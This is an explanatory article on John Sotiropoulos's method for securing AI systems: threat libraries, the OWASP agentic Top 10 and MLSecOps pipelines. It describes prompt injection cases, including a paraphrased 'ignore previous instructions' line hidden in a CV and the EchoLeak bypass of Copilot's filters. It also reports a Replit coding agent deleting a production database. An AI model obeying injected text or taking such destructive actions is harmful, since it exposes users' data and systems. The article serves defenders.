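# John Sotiropoulos on secure-by-design AI, threat modeling and MLSecOps

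## What he takes from application security and what he adds

John Sotiropoulos is a security practitioner known for a method of building security into artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the start of their design. He came to AI from ordinary software, where he worked as a developer, chief technology officer, vice-president of engineering and chief architect, according to his 2025 conference biography from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit that publishes community security guidance. He was a senior security architect at the IT services company Kainos when he co-wrote *Navigating the present to safeguard the future* (Haber, Sotiropoulos and Brink, 2023), a commentary on the UK's AI safety summit. By 2025 he headed AI security there, and he has since founded his own firm, Deep Cyber. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's profile *John Sotiropoulos*,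 he sits on the project's board, co-leads its Agentic Security Initiative and chairs its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks in agents (systems in which a language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out).

Sotiropoulos sets out his method in *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (2024). The book covers attacks on AI one family at a time, with defences against each, and its last part is about designing systems with all of those attacks in mind. He presents the result as an extension of existing security practice.

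### The controls he starts from

Application security is the work of protecting software and its data from misuse. Sotiropoulos begins with its three usual goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, which engineers enforce with encryption. Integrity means that unauthorised people can't alter the data unnoticed. Engineers check it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if even one byte of the file does. Availability means that the system stays up when people need it, so companies run spare servers.

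Several everyday controls serve those goals. Access control determines what each account may do. Hardening removes anything the system doesn't need that an intruder could use, such as open ports, default passwords and idle services. Scanning tools compare a program's code and libraries with lists of known flaws. DevSecOps builds such checks into the automated development and operation of software, so a change with a known flaw fails the day a developer submits it instead of staying in the product until the next annual test.

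Early in the book, Sotiropoulos applies this baseline to a small image recognition service that he built as a practice target. The measures described in O'Reilly's *Introduction to Adversarial AI* include vulnerability and code scanning, access control, AES encryption and AIDE, which detects changes to files on a server. In chapter 3, he successfully attacks the service despite these measures.

### The aircraft at the border

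Sotiropoulos asks the reader to imagine that the image service detects airplanes and alerts border control to attempted intrusions. The service is hardened, so criminals cannot break in and tamper with the model. But they own the airplane, so they have some control over the picture without breaking in.

An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, then reports the label with the highest score. Training determines how each pixel affects each score. An attacker who can work out those effects, from a copy of the model or by sending it many test pictures, can look for a small change to a picture of an airplane that lowers the score for "airplane" below another label's. The classifier would then report the wrong label, though a person would still see an airplane.

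In this attack, the picture arrives by the permitted route, so access control lets it through. The hash of the model file matches because nobody touched the file, and the scanner has no known flaw to find. Every control works as intended, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Sotiropoulos concludes that conventional controls protect the environment and the files well but leave the logic inside the model exposed, and he calls traditional cybersecurity "inadequate" against this class of attack.

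He uses the term "adversarial AI" for attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. The airplane trick is evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding mislabelled photographs so that the model learns to overlook any aircraft with a certain tail marking. Model theft can happen through ordinary use of the service. The attacker submits thousands of pictures, records the answers and trains a copy on them, and can then rehearse an evasion on the copy in private. A patient attacker can also steal data by inferring from the model's responses what was in its training set. Prompt injection, which is specific to language models, is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Of these attacks, it is the hardest to reconcile with Sotiropoulos's claim of continuity with older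 practice.

A thought experiment can't show that attackers will exploit the gap it reveals. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) points out that someone who wants to change a model's output can also compromise the computer it runs on, and that attackers already have well-practised ways of doing so. On that view, AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Sotiropoulos disagrees with this less than he seems to, because his border example assumes a service that he has hardened in the preceding pages. Both positions imply that a company should do its scanning and patching before it studies adversarial pictures.

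### From government guidelines to a working method

By secure by design, Sotiropoulos means considering security risks and their mitigations deliberately while building a new system. A Help Net Security review of *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* picks out the same theme in the later chapters, that teams cannot bolt AI security on afterwards. He bases the methodology on NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart issued in November 2023 together with agencies from sixteen other countries. They apply to all types of AI systems and not only the most advanced models, as CISA (2023) stressed at the launch. The guidelines cover four areas of a system's life:

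- Secure design. The team models the threats, asks whether the task needs AI at all, weighs security when choosing a model, and restricts the actions that AI components can trigger.
- Secure development. The team vets its suppliers, keeps track of models, data, prompts and logs as valuable assets, and documents where the training data came from.
- Secure deployment. The team protects the model both from theft of its files and from extraction through repeated queries, prepares for incidents, and releases nothing before a security evaluation such as red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would).
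- Secure operation and maintenance. The team monitors inputs and outputs, treats major updates like new versions, and shares what it learns with others.

Most of this describes the state a well-run organisation should be in, but the guidelines give little detail on how to reach it. They cover threat modelling, on which much of the rest depends, in two paragraphs, with no list of threats to check and no procedure for checking them. Sotiropoulos provides a sequence of steps, each of which uses the results of the one before. The aircraft detector can illustrate these steps, although the book's own example is a supermarket's recipe app.

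He starts by building a threat library, a working list of threats that a team checks its design against. He draws on the attack catalogues maintained by NIST (the US standards institute), the research nonprofit MITRE and OWASP. He adds classic cyber threats, which NIST's catalogue of AI attacks mostly omits. He also drops NIST's finer subcategories to keep the list short enough to use, because, as Packt's *AI threat taxonomy mapping* explains, too much detail can overwhelm the exercise.

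The threat model combines that list with the system's design: its parts, the data that flows between them, and the trust boundaries between what the team secures itself and what it does not control. The result is a set of threats, each tied to a specific place in the system. For the detector, these would include evasion at the camera feed, poisoning at the store of training photographs, model theft at the query interface, and ordinary ransomware on the server.

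Nobody can address all of these threats at once, so a risk assessment ranks them. Packt's *Building our threat library* defines risk as the potential for loss or damage when a threat exploits a vulnerability, and likelihood is part of the measure. Evasion would rank high for the detector because smugglers have a motive and can repaint their own aircraft. Model theft might rank lower by itself, but a stolen copy makes evasion easier, so it makes sense to assess the threats together.

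The next step is security design, in which Sotiropoulos has the team choose a mitigation for each ranked risk and map it to a specific control, taken where possible from an industry standard such as OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). The team then fits the controls into the architecture without badly degrading the system's function or speed. He prefers standard controls because architects and engineers already understand them, tools are likely to support them, and a third party can verify the resulting design. Such standards cover a lock on the training store but not the defence against repainted aircraft, which might be a radar feed that the classifier cannot override.

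Testing checks whether the finished controls work. Sotiropoulos considers testing the conventional parts well understood and again points to the ASVS. For AI, he adds benchmarking and verifying third-party models, testing data for anomalies, and measuring how well the model withstands adversarial inputs. For language models, he also cites a newer OWASP verification standard with three levels of assurance, where the sensitivity of the data determines the level.

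The last stage is operation, where the controls have to keep working as the data, the model and the attackers change. Sotiropoulos relies here on MLSecOps, the automated management of models with security controls built into each stage, and calls it a fundamental enabler of the whole approach. Logs, incidents and surprises from operation should feed back into the threat model.

A security architect who has never worked with machine learning would recognise nearly all of this, because securing a payment system involves the same steps of modelling threats, ranking them, attaching controls and verifying those controls. Within these steps, Sotiropoulos adds new entries to the threat library, new kinds of test, and the idea that a folder of photographs can be a point of attack.

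### Where the extension strains

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a January talk that NIST hosts, draws the threats as accumulating layers, in which older threats remain as new ones are added. The first layer is traditional cyber security, with data theft, phishing and ransomware. Predictive machine learning adds poisoning, evasion and extraction, language models add prompt injection and excessive agency, and agents add tool misuse, abuse of identities and the poisoning of an agent's memory. As a description of what a defender faces, this is hard to dispute. But calling AI security an "extension" of application security can also suggest that the new threats can be handled the old way, where one person finds a flaw, another publishes a fix, and the fix is added to a standard.

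In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued against that assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. He wrote that security professionals keep mistaking prompt injection for a familiar problem. The NCSC is one of the two agencies whose guidelines Sotiropoulos builds on.

The familiar problem, SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text directly into the SQL, the visitor can type a quotation mark followed by SQL of their own, which ends the intended query early and adds a command. The database then runs the visitor's data as an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command, whatever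 it contains.

Prompt injection, like SQL injection, lets data act as instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and pastes in the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant. But here there is no separate blank for the data. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks some words as instructions and others as data. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, label the untrusted text, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that these measures all overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't have it, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

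He instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so a team can only reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

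The argument rests on how current models work, and David C hedges it ("may never"). A future design with a separate channel for instructions would reopen the question. For the systems that companies are installing now, the argument seems right, and it affects the step in Sotiropoulos's method where a team maps threats to controls. A tester can confirm that a standard control has closed a SQL injection hole, but a tester who fails to get past a prompt injection filter has learned only that those attempts failed, and there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A verifiable design therefore means something weaker for prompt injection. The controls step has to produce either a statement of the remaining risk with the name of someone who accepts it, or a decision to build the system without a language model.

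The rest of the method holds up well. David C himself advises constraining what the system can do with safeguards that involve no language model, withholding privileged tools from a model that is processing a stranger's text, and logging enough to notice failed attempts, all of which are habits of a security architect. He aligns this advice with a European standard that grew out of the UK code of practice for which Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide. The 2023 guidelines already told providers to check that AI suits the task and to warn users about risks they cannot mitigate.

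EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a practical test of these ideas. Copilot answers questions by fetching relevant emails and documents and adding them to the model's prompt. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how one crafted email could therefore make it leak confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. The email's wording got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection, and an unusual way of writing links got past the filter that removes them. The link pointed to an image, which loads automatically, and the request for it carried the stolen data through a Microsoft Teams address that the security policy allowed. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral report no known use of it by real attackers, so the case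 shows that such an attack was possible in a widely sold product but is little evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

Sotiropoulos argued in the January 2026 talk that zero trust still matters but is not enough alone. Zero trust is the principle that a system should check every request afresh, wherever on the network it comes from. Copilot would pass such checks, because it leaked the data using the victim's own permissions. He adds least privilege that takes account of agents, validation of content, monitoring of use, and separation of duties. Three of these are old ideas applied to agents. Content validation is the one most specific to AI, and it is also the kind of defence that the email bypassed.

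He does not rank the four. David C's reasoning suggests limiting privilege first and relying on filters only to make attacks less likely to succeed. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly to Copilot, the rule would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also stop Copilot from answering any question that needs both a stranger's email and the user's files, and answering such questions is a large part of why companies buy it.

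## How he threat-models an AI system

### The threat library and its three sources

Researchers keep publishing new variants of known attacks, and a team that tried to follow them all would never finish a threat model. Sotiropoulos therefore wants formal categories that are stable enough for a team to classify a new variant without getting lost in its details. The three catalogues his threat library draws on cover many of the same attacks but serve different purposes.

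MITRE ATLAS records what attackers do. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, it separates tactics (what the attacker wants at a given moment, such as access to a model) from techniques (how they get it). Put in order, the entries trace an attack from its first step to the damage. Sotiropoulos also values its use of STIX, a standard format that threat intelligence tools can read. With those tools, a company can link an entry in its threat model to reports of real attackers and keep watching for those attackers after launch.

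Most of the library maps directly onto NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Packt lists one-to-one matches for data poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model reprogramming, model extraction, prompt injection and data disclosure, among others.

The third catalogue, the OWASP AI Exchange, is a free guide of more than 200 pages. It groups threats by whether the attacker acts while the model is being developed, through ordinary use of the model, or by breaking into the running system. It also distinguishes six kinds of harm, including leaks of the training data, the model itself and whatever users send to it.

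Sotiropoulos adds classic cyber threats to NIST's attacks because a team has to defend the whole system. He also divides supply-chain attacks more finely than NIST does. In his January 2026 talk, he separates service providers, malware-carrying models, software packages, models and datasets, and agents and their tool servers. These divisions are useful because they need different checks. A malware scanner can catch code hidden in a model file, but it can't detect that a model was trained on poisoned data, because the poisoning only makes the model's weights slightly different.

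Leaving out NIST's subcategories keeps the library short but loses some useful detail. The AI Exchange, for example, separates evasion by an attacker who can inspect the model from evasion by one who can only query it. One line for "evasion" is enough to list the threat, but the distinction matters when the team estimates likelihood. If a company builds on a public model, an attacker can download the same model and practise on it.

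### Enhanced FoodieAI

The team then needs a design to check the library against. Sotiropoulos uses Enhanced FoodieAI, the mobile version of a supermarket chain's recipe chatbot, which combines predictive and generative AI.

As Sotiropoulos describes it, a user photographs a dish and the app sends the picture to the supermarket's ingredient recognition service. A model there identifies the ingredients and matches them with the ingredients database. The service returns the list to the app, which sends it to the FoodieAI chatbot and asks for recipes and advice on nutrition and health. The app is for the UK only, and users must log in.

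The list passes through the phone on its way from one AI component to the other, so anyone who can modify the app or imitate its requests can replace "tomatoes, basil" with instructions to the chatbot.

Six systems are outside the trust boundary: the social login service, ChatGPT, the model repositories Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, an external image database for ingredient recognition, and the sales and marketing system, which supplies ingredient data, prices and user reviews. Sotiropoulos says the team still needs to secure its communication with them. He also leaves the mobile app to another team to keep the threat model simple. The critical assets are commercial: the ingredients database, the fine-tuning dataset, and the embeddings, which are numerical versions of text that a program can search by meaning. He says the system contains no personal data.

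Once all this is written down, the team can go through the library, identify where in the design each threat could occur, and rank the results. Sotiropoulos says the simplest risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact. Many organisations have their own, more elaborate formula, often measuring impact in money. A risk owner, who is responsible for managing that area of risk, guides the process and signs off the result. If the organisation has no formal risk model, the team has to agree on an approach with the risk owner.

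The threats and scores below are an illustration, on scales of 1 to 5, and not Sotiropoulos's own figures.

| Threat | Where it enters | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ingredient list or user reviews | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Poisoned model | Download from a public repository | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Stolen key to the ChatGPT account | Server settings | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Evasion | Photo upload | 1 | 4 | 4 |

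Prompt injection is easy to try, but this chatbot can only give advice, which limits the damage. Evasion was the main worry for the aircraft detector and comes last here, because a user who tricks the recogniser is mostly fooling themselves about their own dinner. Its impact is still a 4, since a missed peanut could seriously harm someone with an allergy. (The recogniser will sometimes miss peanuts with no attacker involved, and the team needs ordinary quality testing for that.)

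Small changes in the ratings can change the order. If the team rates the likelihood of a poisoned model at 3 instead of 2, the risk's score rises to 15 and it moves to first place, yet the team has little evidence for choosing either number. Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a near-impossible disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). The risk owner's signature matters because the team can't settle the order by arithmetic, so someone with authority has to accept a judgement.

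### What the example's assumptions could hide

Placing the model repositories outside the trust boundary correctly shows who is responsible for them, because a supermarket can't run Hugging Face's security. But securing the communication only prevents tampering in transit. A model poisoned before upload still arrives poisoned, even over an encrypted link and with a matching hash. User reviews have the same problem because strangers write them, and a review can contain an instruction for the chatbot even when the connection to the sales system is secure.

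Sotiropoulos presumably uses "outside our boundary" to mean that nothing from there deserves trust, so a team would check every model, image and review on arrival. If the phrase meant "not our problem", the team would drop the second row of the table, and he would have little use for his more detailed supply-chain entries.

The claim of "no personal data" is harder to defend. A social login supplies at least an account identifier. A photo of a meal may show the people around the table, and phone photos often include the time and place in their metadata. Someone who asks whether a dish is safe for a diabetic has probably revealed something about their own health or a relative's. UK data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, and the question may go on to ChatGPT.

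He may mean that the system doesn't store any of this, but the AI Exchange counts a leak of users' input as a harm in its own right, and server logs often keep data that nobody meant to store. On the scale above, a leak of conversation logs might score 3 × 4, the same as prompt injection. Under the assumption, it wouldn't be in the table, and a risk owner who could dispute its score is unlikely to notice that it's missing.

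### From a chatbot to agents

If the supermarket let FoodieAI fill a basket and pay for it, the chatbot would become an agent, and the team would have to model new threats. Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario of SAP co-led the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative's guide to these threats, *Agentic AI* (2025), which describes 17 of them with mitigations for each.

The guide uses six yes-or-no questions instead of an established method such as STRIDE, in which an analyst checks each part of a system diagram against six categories, including spoofing and tampering. Its contributors argue that formal methods can deter newcomers, which is similar to the reasoning for leaving out NIST's subcategories. The questions are whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents.

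Each "yes" adds a group of threats. For the shopping version of FoodieAI, tools add the threat of misuse. In the guide's example, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one, and the same could happen with groceries. Memory adds the threat of poisoning, as when an attacker repeatedly tells an AI travel agent that charter flights are free until it books them without payment. The guide leaves general software and language-model threats to other OWASP documents, so a team needs those too.

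Seventeen threats are still a lot for a busy team. In December 2025, the initiative released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the entries:

1. Agent goal hijack: hidden text replaces the agent's objective with an attacker's.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm.
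3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with authority it should not have.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: the agent loads a poisoned tool, prompt or model while running.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: planted information distorts later tasks.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: someone forges or alters messages between agents.
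8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and becomes a kind of insider threat.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", and they attach a named incident to six of the ten. Some of the incidents are weaker evidence than that suggests. EchoLeak had no known victims. An attacker got a prompt for wiping users' systems into an official update of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, but according to the guide the prompt failed to execute as intended. At Replit, however, a coding agent did delete a production database.

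The categories also overlap. The launch post lists Amazon Q under tool misuse and Replit under rogue agents, while a version of the guide from the same month lists both under supply chain. The overlap does little harm if a team uses the list to prompt questions about a design, but it would make the list a poor basis for counting incidents.

Sotiropoulos illustrates the third entry with a leaked GitHub token. A coding assistant holds the token, which works like a password, so that it can manage the settings of code repositories. The assistant hands part of a task to an orchestration agent, which coordinates work and has few privileges of its own. Agents often carry credentials in their working context, memory or tool responses, and here the handover includes the token.

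Nothing visibly goes wrong until an attacker sends the orchestration agent a crafted request. The agent acts on it with the inherited token, which GitHub accepts because it is valid, and makes a private repository public or deletes it. This is another confused deputy problem, except that the agent acquired its privileges by accident.

A conventional threat model could easily miss this. Both agents belong to the company and sit inside the trust boundary, so a team that focuses on what crosses the boundary would pay little attention to a handover between them. The team would have to draw another boundary between agents with different privileges. Sotiropoulos's mitigations include tying tokens to a single workflow and rechecking authorisation as the work proceeds. The guide also bans passing privileges between agents except in predefined workflows.

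### The exposure spectrum

Few companies will face all ten risks at once, so Sotiropoulos helps them choose where to look by arranging agents on an eight-level spectrum, with a risk rating and a shortlist of Top 10 entries for each level. The first level is an assistant contained by its vendor, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which he rates low. Agents built into business software, such as Salesforce Einstein, and AI coding tools, such as Cursor, are low to medium. Agents that office staff assemble from ready-made connectors are medium to high, as are single agents that a company's developers write. He gives a high rating to agents that use third-party tools and to internal teams of agents. Only the last level, federated agents that work across organisations, is rated critical.

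These ratings don't match his own examples very well. EchoLeak hit Copilot, which he places at the lowest level, yet he describes its impact as data theft without a click. Replit is among his examples for the third level. The mismatch is smaller if the ratings describe how complicated the risk is, as his label for that row, "risk complexity", suggests. A simple assistant has fewer connections to analyse, but it may still be able to read a company's most valuable files. A team can use the spectrum to judge how much modelling it faces, but it still has to score likelihood and impact.

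### Incident data in the 2026 list

Better incident data would reduce the guesswork in estimating likelihood. OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, which Sotiropoulos helped found, first used incident data in its August 2026 edition. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that 6,639 recorded incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' views for the rest. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also expanded the list's mappings to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and the agentic Top 10, which makes the list easier to fit into a library like Sotiropoulos's.

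Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept the first two places. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, in which heavy use exhausts a service or its budget, rose from tenth to sixth. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and improper output handling fell from fifth to last. The full list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* has "hidden context exposure" in eighth place and no entry named system prompt leakage, which was on the 2025 list.

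Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. The 4 for prompt injection in the FoodieAI table therefore rests on expert opinion. Excessive agency has stronger evidence behind it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says it is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

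### Does threat modelling an AI system work?

There is little evidence, and none of it tests Sotiropoulos's own method. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published methods to a real system at a small company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them, partly using language models. The researchers compared the threats they found with each method against the nine relevant categories in OWASP's 2025 list.

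Two of the methods each covered four of the nine risks, and the third covered three. All three found data poisoning, information disclosure and excessive consumption, but missed supply-chain vulnerabilities, excessive agency, improper output handling, system prompt leakage and misinformation. The third method also missed prompt injection, although the system reads email from strangers.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods from a written summary, without trying them. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software tool. One developer said of data leakage through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

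The researchers studied only one system, and they measured coverage of a list rather than detection of real flaws. Still, the result supports Sotiropoulos's attention to the library. None of the three catalogues had explicit supply-chain entries for generative AI, and none of the three analyses found a supply-chain threat. His library has such entries, and the agentic guide covers excessive agency. He would probably have done better on both, though nobody has run the comparison.

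Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring real flaws in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They count how many known vulnerabilities a threat model helps find in two deliberately vulnerable applications, AzureGoat and VulnBank. They compare their own tool, which uses a language model to help build the threat model, with Microsoft's conventional one. Because the flaws are already known, the score doesn't depend on experts agreeing about what a complete threat model should contain. The same test would work for Sotiropoulos's library, given an application with planted AI flaws.

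*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong, 2026) presents a framework that adapts STRIDE to AI. In a sandbox test on one chatbot, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15% after a six-phase assessment. Because the test only compared results before and after the whole assessment, it can't separate the effect of the threat model from that of fixes any competent tester would have suggested.

No published study seems to have followed companies over time to see whether those that threat-model their AI systems suffer fewer incidents.

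## MLSecOps and red teaming across the AI lifecycle

A threat model produces a list of controls, which teams must reapply whenever the code, data or model changes. In ordinary software, DevSecOps automates this work. Machine learning teams use MLOps to automate how they manage a model's data, training, deployment and monitoring. Sotiropoulos calls MLOps an "invaluable platform for good governance" and says this helps security, but he thinks it has lacked the emphasis on security that DevSecOps brought to software operations.

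People can mistake good records for security. Even when an MLOps log records that a model was trained on version 14 of a dataset with a particular set of options, engineers can't tell from the log whether someone tampered with that data beforehand.

Early MLSecOps added security tools to existing MLOps pipelines, which Sotiropoulos considers tentative but encouraging. But a scanner in a training pipeline covers only what goes through that pipeline. A data scientist who downloads a model into a notebook (an interactive document for running code) bypasses it, and so does a team that rents a model from a vendor instead of training one. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these pipelines, cites a 2022 incident involving Google Colab as a warning about malicious scripts in shared notebooks.

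### MLSecOps 2.0

Sotiropoulos proposes a framework he calls MLSecOps 2.0, which begins by mapping a system's lifecycle stages. These vary with where the model and data come from, who hosts the model, whether it is predictive or generative, and how the team packages the result. They differ even within the supermarket's recipe app. Its team adapts and runs the ingredient recogniser, but the chatbot depends on ChatGPT, which the team cannot retrain or inspect.

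Some steps recur across projects, such as obtaining, evaluating and releasing a model. Sotiropoulos turns these into reusable patterns. Each pattern sets out the security controls for a step and the roles of the CI pipeline, the MLOps platform and source control. A team starting a new project can then combine existing patterns instead of inventing a pipeline.

He wants one orchestrator to run all of this, ideally from a single control pane, and calls continuous integration (CI) pipelines "an ideal candidate". A CI pipeline automatically builds and tests each change a developer submits, and it can block the change if a test fails. It can run almost any tool, from a malware scanner to a training job. It also handles the app and the server settings, whereas an MLOps platform mostly deals with the model.

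### One model's route to production

In the book, Sotiropoulos builds a small platform from two widely used tools, Jenkins and MLflow. Jenkins runs the CI pipeline. MLflow records training runs and stores the finished models in a registry, which JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* describes as version control for models. He uses the platform to secure Enhanced FoodieAI, whose team has fine-tuned ResNet50, a public image recognition network.

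Sotiropoulos starts with the downloaded model, which the pipeline scans for malware and serialization vulnerabilities. Serializing a model means turning it into a file, and some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. The pipeline also registers the file's hash so that later stages can detect a swapped file.

The rest of the route is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the supermarket wants the recogniser to learn forty new ingredients.

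Jenkins first checks the new training photos. It compares each file's hash with a signed list of photos the team has reviewed, and counts the photos under each label. It stops the run if a file isn't on the list or if a count has jumped without explanation, as it would if 2,000 pictures of peanuts arrived labelled "chickpea". Poisoned photos will still pass if a reviewer let them onto the list.

Training then runs on a fresh machine, with fixed library versions and a credential that can only read the approved photos. The run fails if it uses unreviewed code, if it tries to contact an unlisted address, or if the new model does worse than the old one on ordinary test photos. An engineer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can often rebuild the program from its source and compare hashes. That check is hard to use on a model, because two training runs on the same data usually give slightly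 different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

Next, Jenkins scans the finished model file and the libraries that will ship with it. The build fails if the scan finds hidden code or a library with a serious known flaw.

The robustness test takes longer. Let f be the classifier, x a test photo and y its correct label. A program searches for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes f(x + δ) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is the share of test photos for which the search finds no such change. The search includes δ = 0, so photos that the model already gets wrong count against it. Suppose the model correctly identifies 930 of 1,000 unaltered photos, and the search finds no such change for 610 of them. The model passes if the threshold is 600. But the true number of robust photos is at most 610, because a better search might find changes that this one missed.

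The threshold should come from the threat model. Evasion ranked last for FoodieAI, so a threshold of 600 may be enough. An aircraft detector would need a much higher threshold. It would also need to be tested with changes that smugglers could paint on a plane.

MLflow now registers the model with an ML SBOM, a software bill of materials that also lists a system's models and datasets, and where they came from. Sotiropoulos uses CycloneDX, an OWASP format, together with signed attestations. An attestation might record that this exact file passed the malware scan on a given date, and the signature lets others check who issued the statement. Registration fails if an entry is missing or a signature doesn't verify. The SBOM doesn't flag poisoned data. It is most useful if researchers later discover that a public dataset was poisoned, because the supermarket can then look up which of its models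 used that dataset.

A person must review the test results and remaining risks before approving the release. If that person does not accept the risks, the model is not released. Jenkins rejects approval from whoever trained the model. At deployment, the production server recomputes the model file's hash and does not load the file if it differs from the registered one. The server sends 5% of traffic to the new model at first and returns to the old version if errors rise.

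These gates vary a lot in strength. A hash comparison gives a definite answer, while the robustness test gives an estimate that depends on the attack used. Sotiropoulos wrote in 2024 that model evaluation was far less thorough than vulnerability testing for software packages, because AI vulnerability reporting and scanning were "still in their infancy".

None of the gates deals with prompt injection, which came top of the FoodieAI table. Sotiropoulos recognises that language models change the work. Companies mostly use external ones, so they focus more on checking suppliers, inputs and retrieved documents, and on broader evaluation. A CI pipeline can still run a set of test attacks on the chatbot whenever the team edits the instructions or the vendor releases a new version. The outputs vary, so each attack needs many attempts. If an injection works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent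 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 attempts to bring that below 5%, and the result applies only to that wording of the attack.

### The OpenSSF whitepaper

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, covers similar material. It divides the lifecycle into nine stages, from planning and data engineering to serving and monitoring, and maps OWASP's 2023 list of machine learning threats onto them. Supply-chain attacks appear at every stage except monitoring and are the only threat listed for continuous integration (CI). This is consistent with the extra supply-chain detail in Sotiropoulos's threat library.

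The two approaches nearly agree on CI, which OpenSSF also uses to validate data scripts, model code and pipeline logic throughout the lifecycle. But OpenSSF emphasizes people much more. It assigns roles to each of the nine stages, including a security engineer at every stage, and notes that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security on average than software developers do. A pipeline needs assigned roles because when Jenkins rejects a model the night before a launch, someone has to decide whether to fix the model or lower the threshold.

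OpenSSF concentrates on classic machine learning, so Sotiropoulos gives more help with language models. But OpenSSF treats continuous training as a separate stage, in which new data automatically triggers retraining, validation and redeployment, and it lists frequent retraining as a security challenge. Frequent retraining affects the approval gate most, because a model that retrains every night would need 365 approvals a year, and reviewers would soon stop reading the results carefully. It would make more sense for a person to approve the permitted data sources and score limits, and to review only the runs that fall outside them.

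### If someone compromises the orchestrator

To do all this, Jenkins needs access to the training photos, the training machines, the registry and the production server. An intruder who controls Jenkins could skip the robustness test, train the model on poisoned photos, and sign it with the company's real key. The model would then pass the production server's hash and signature checks.

Attackers do target this kind of infrastructure. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes ShadowRay, a weakness in user authentication that attackers exploited to seize computing resources and steal data. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins of IBM studied how an intruder could steal models from MLflow and Amazon SageMaker and move from the training platform to other systems. This is a researcher's demonstration, but it involves one of the two tools in Sotiropoulos's example.

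Without an orchestrator, the credentials would sit in scripts and notebooks across the company, where each leak would expose less but leaks would be more likely. A single orchestrator is probably the better choice if the team limits its power. Jenkins can request a short-lived credential for each job, a separate service can hold the signing key, and two people can review any change to the pipeline. The pipeline also belongs in the threat model, as a component inside the trust boundary whose compromise would have a high impact.

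### Where red teaming fits

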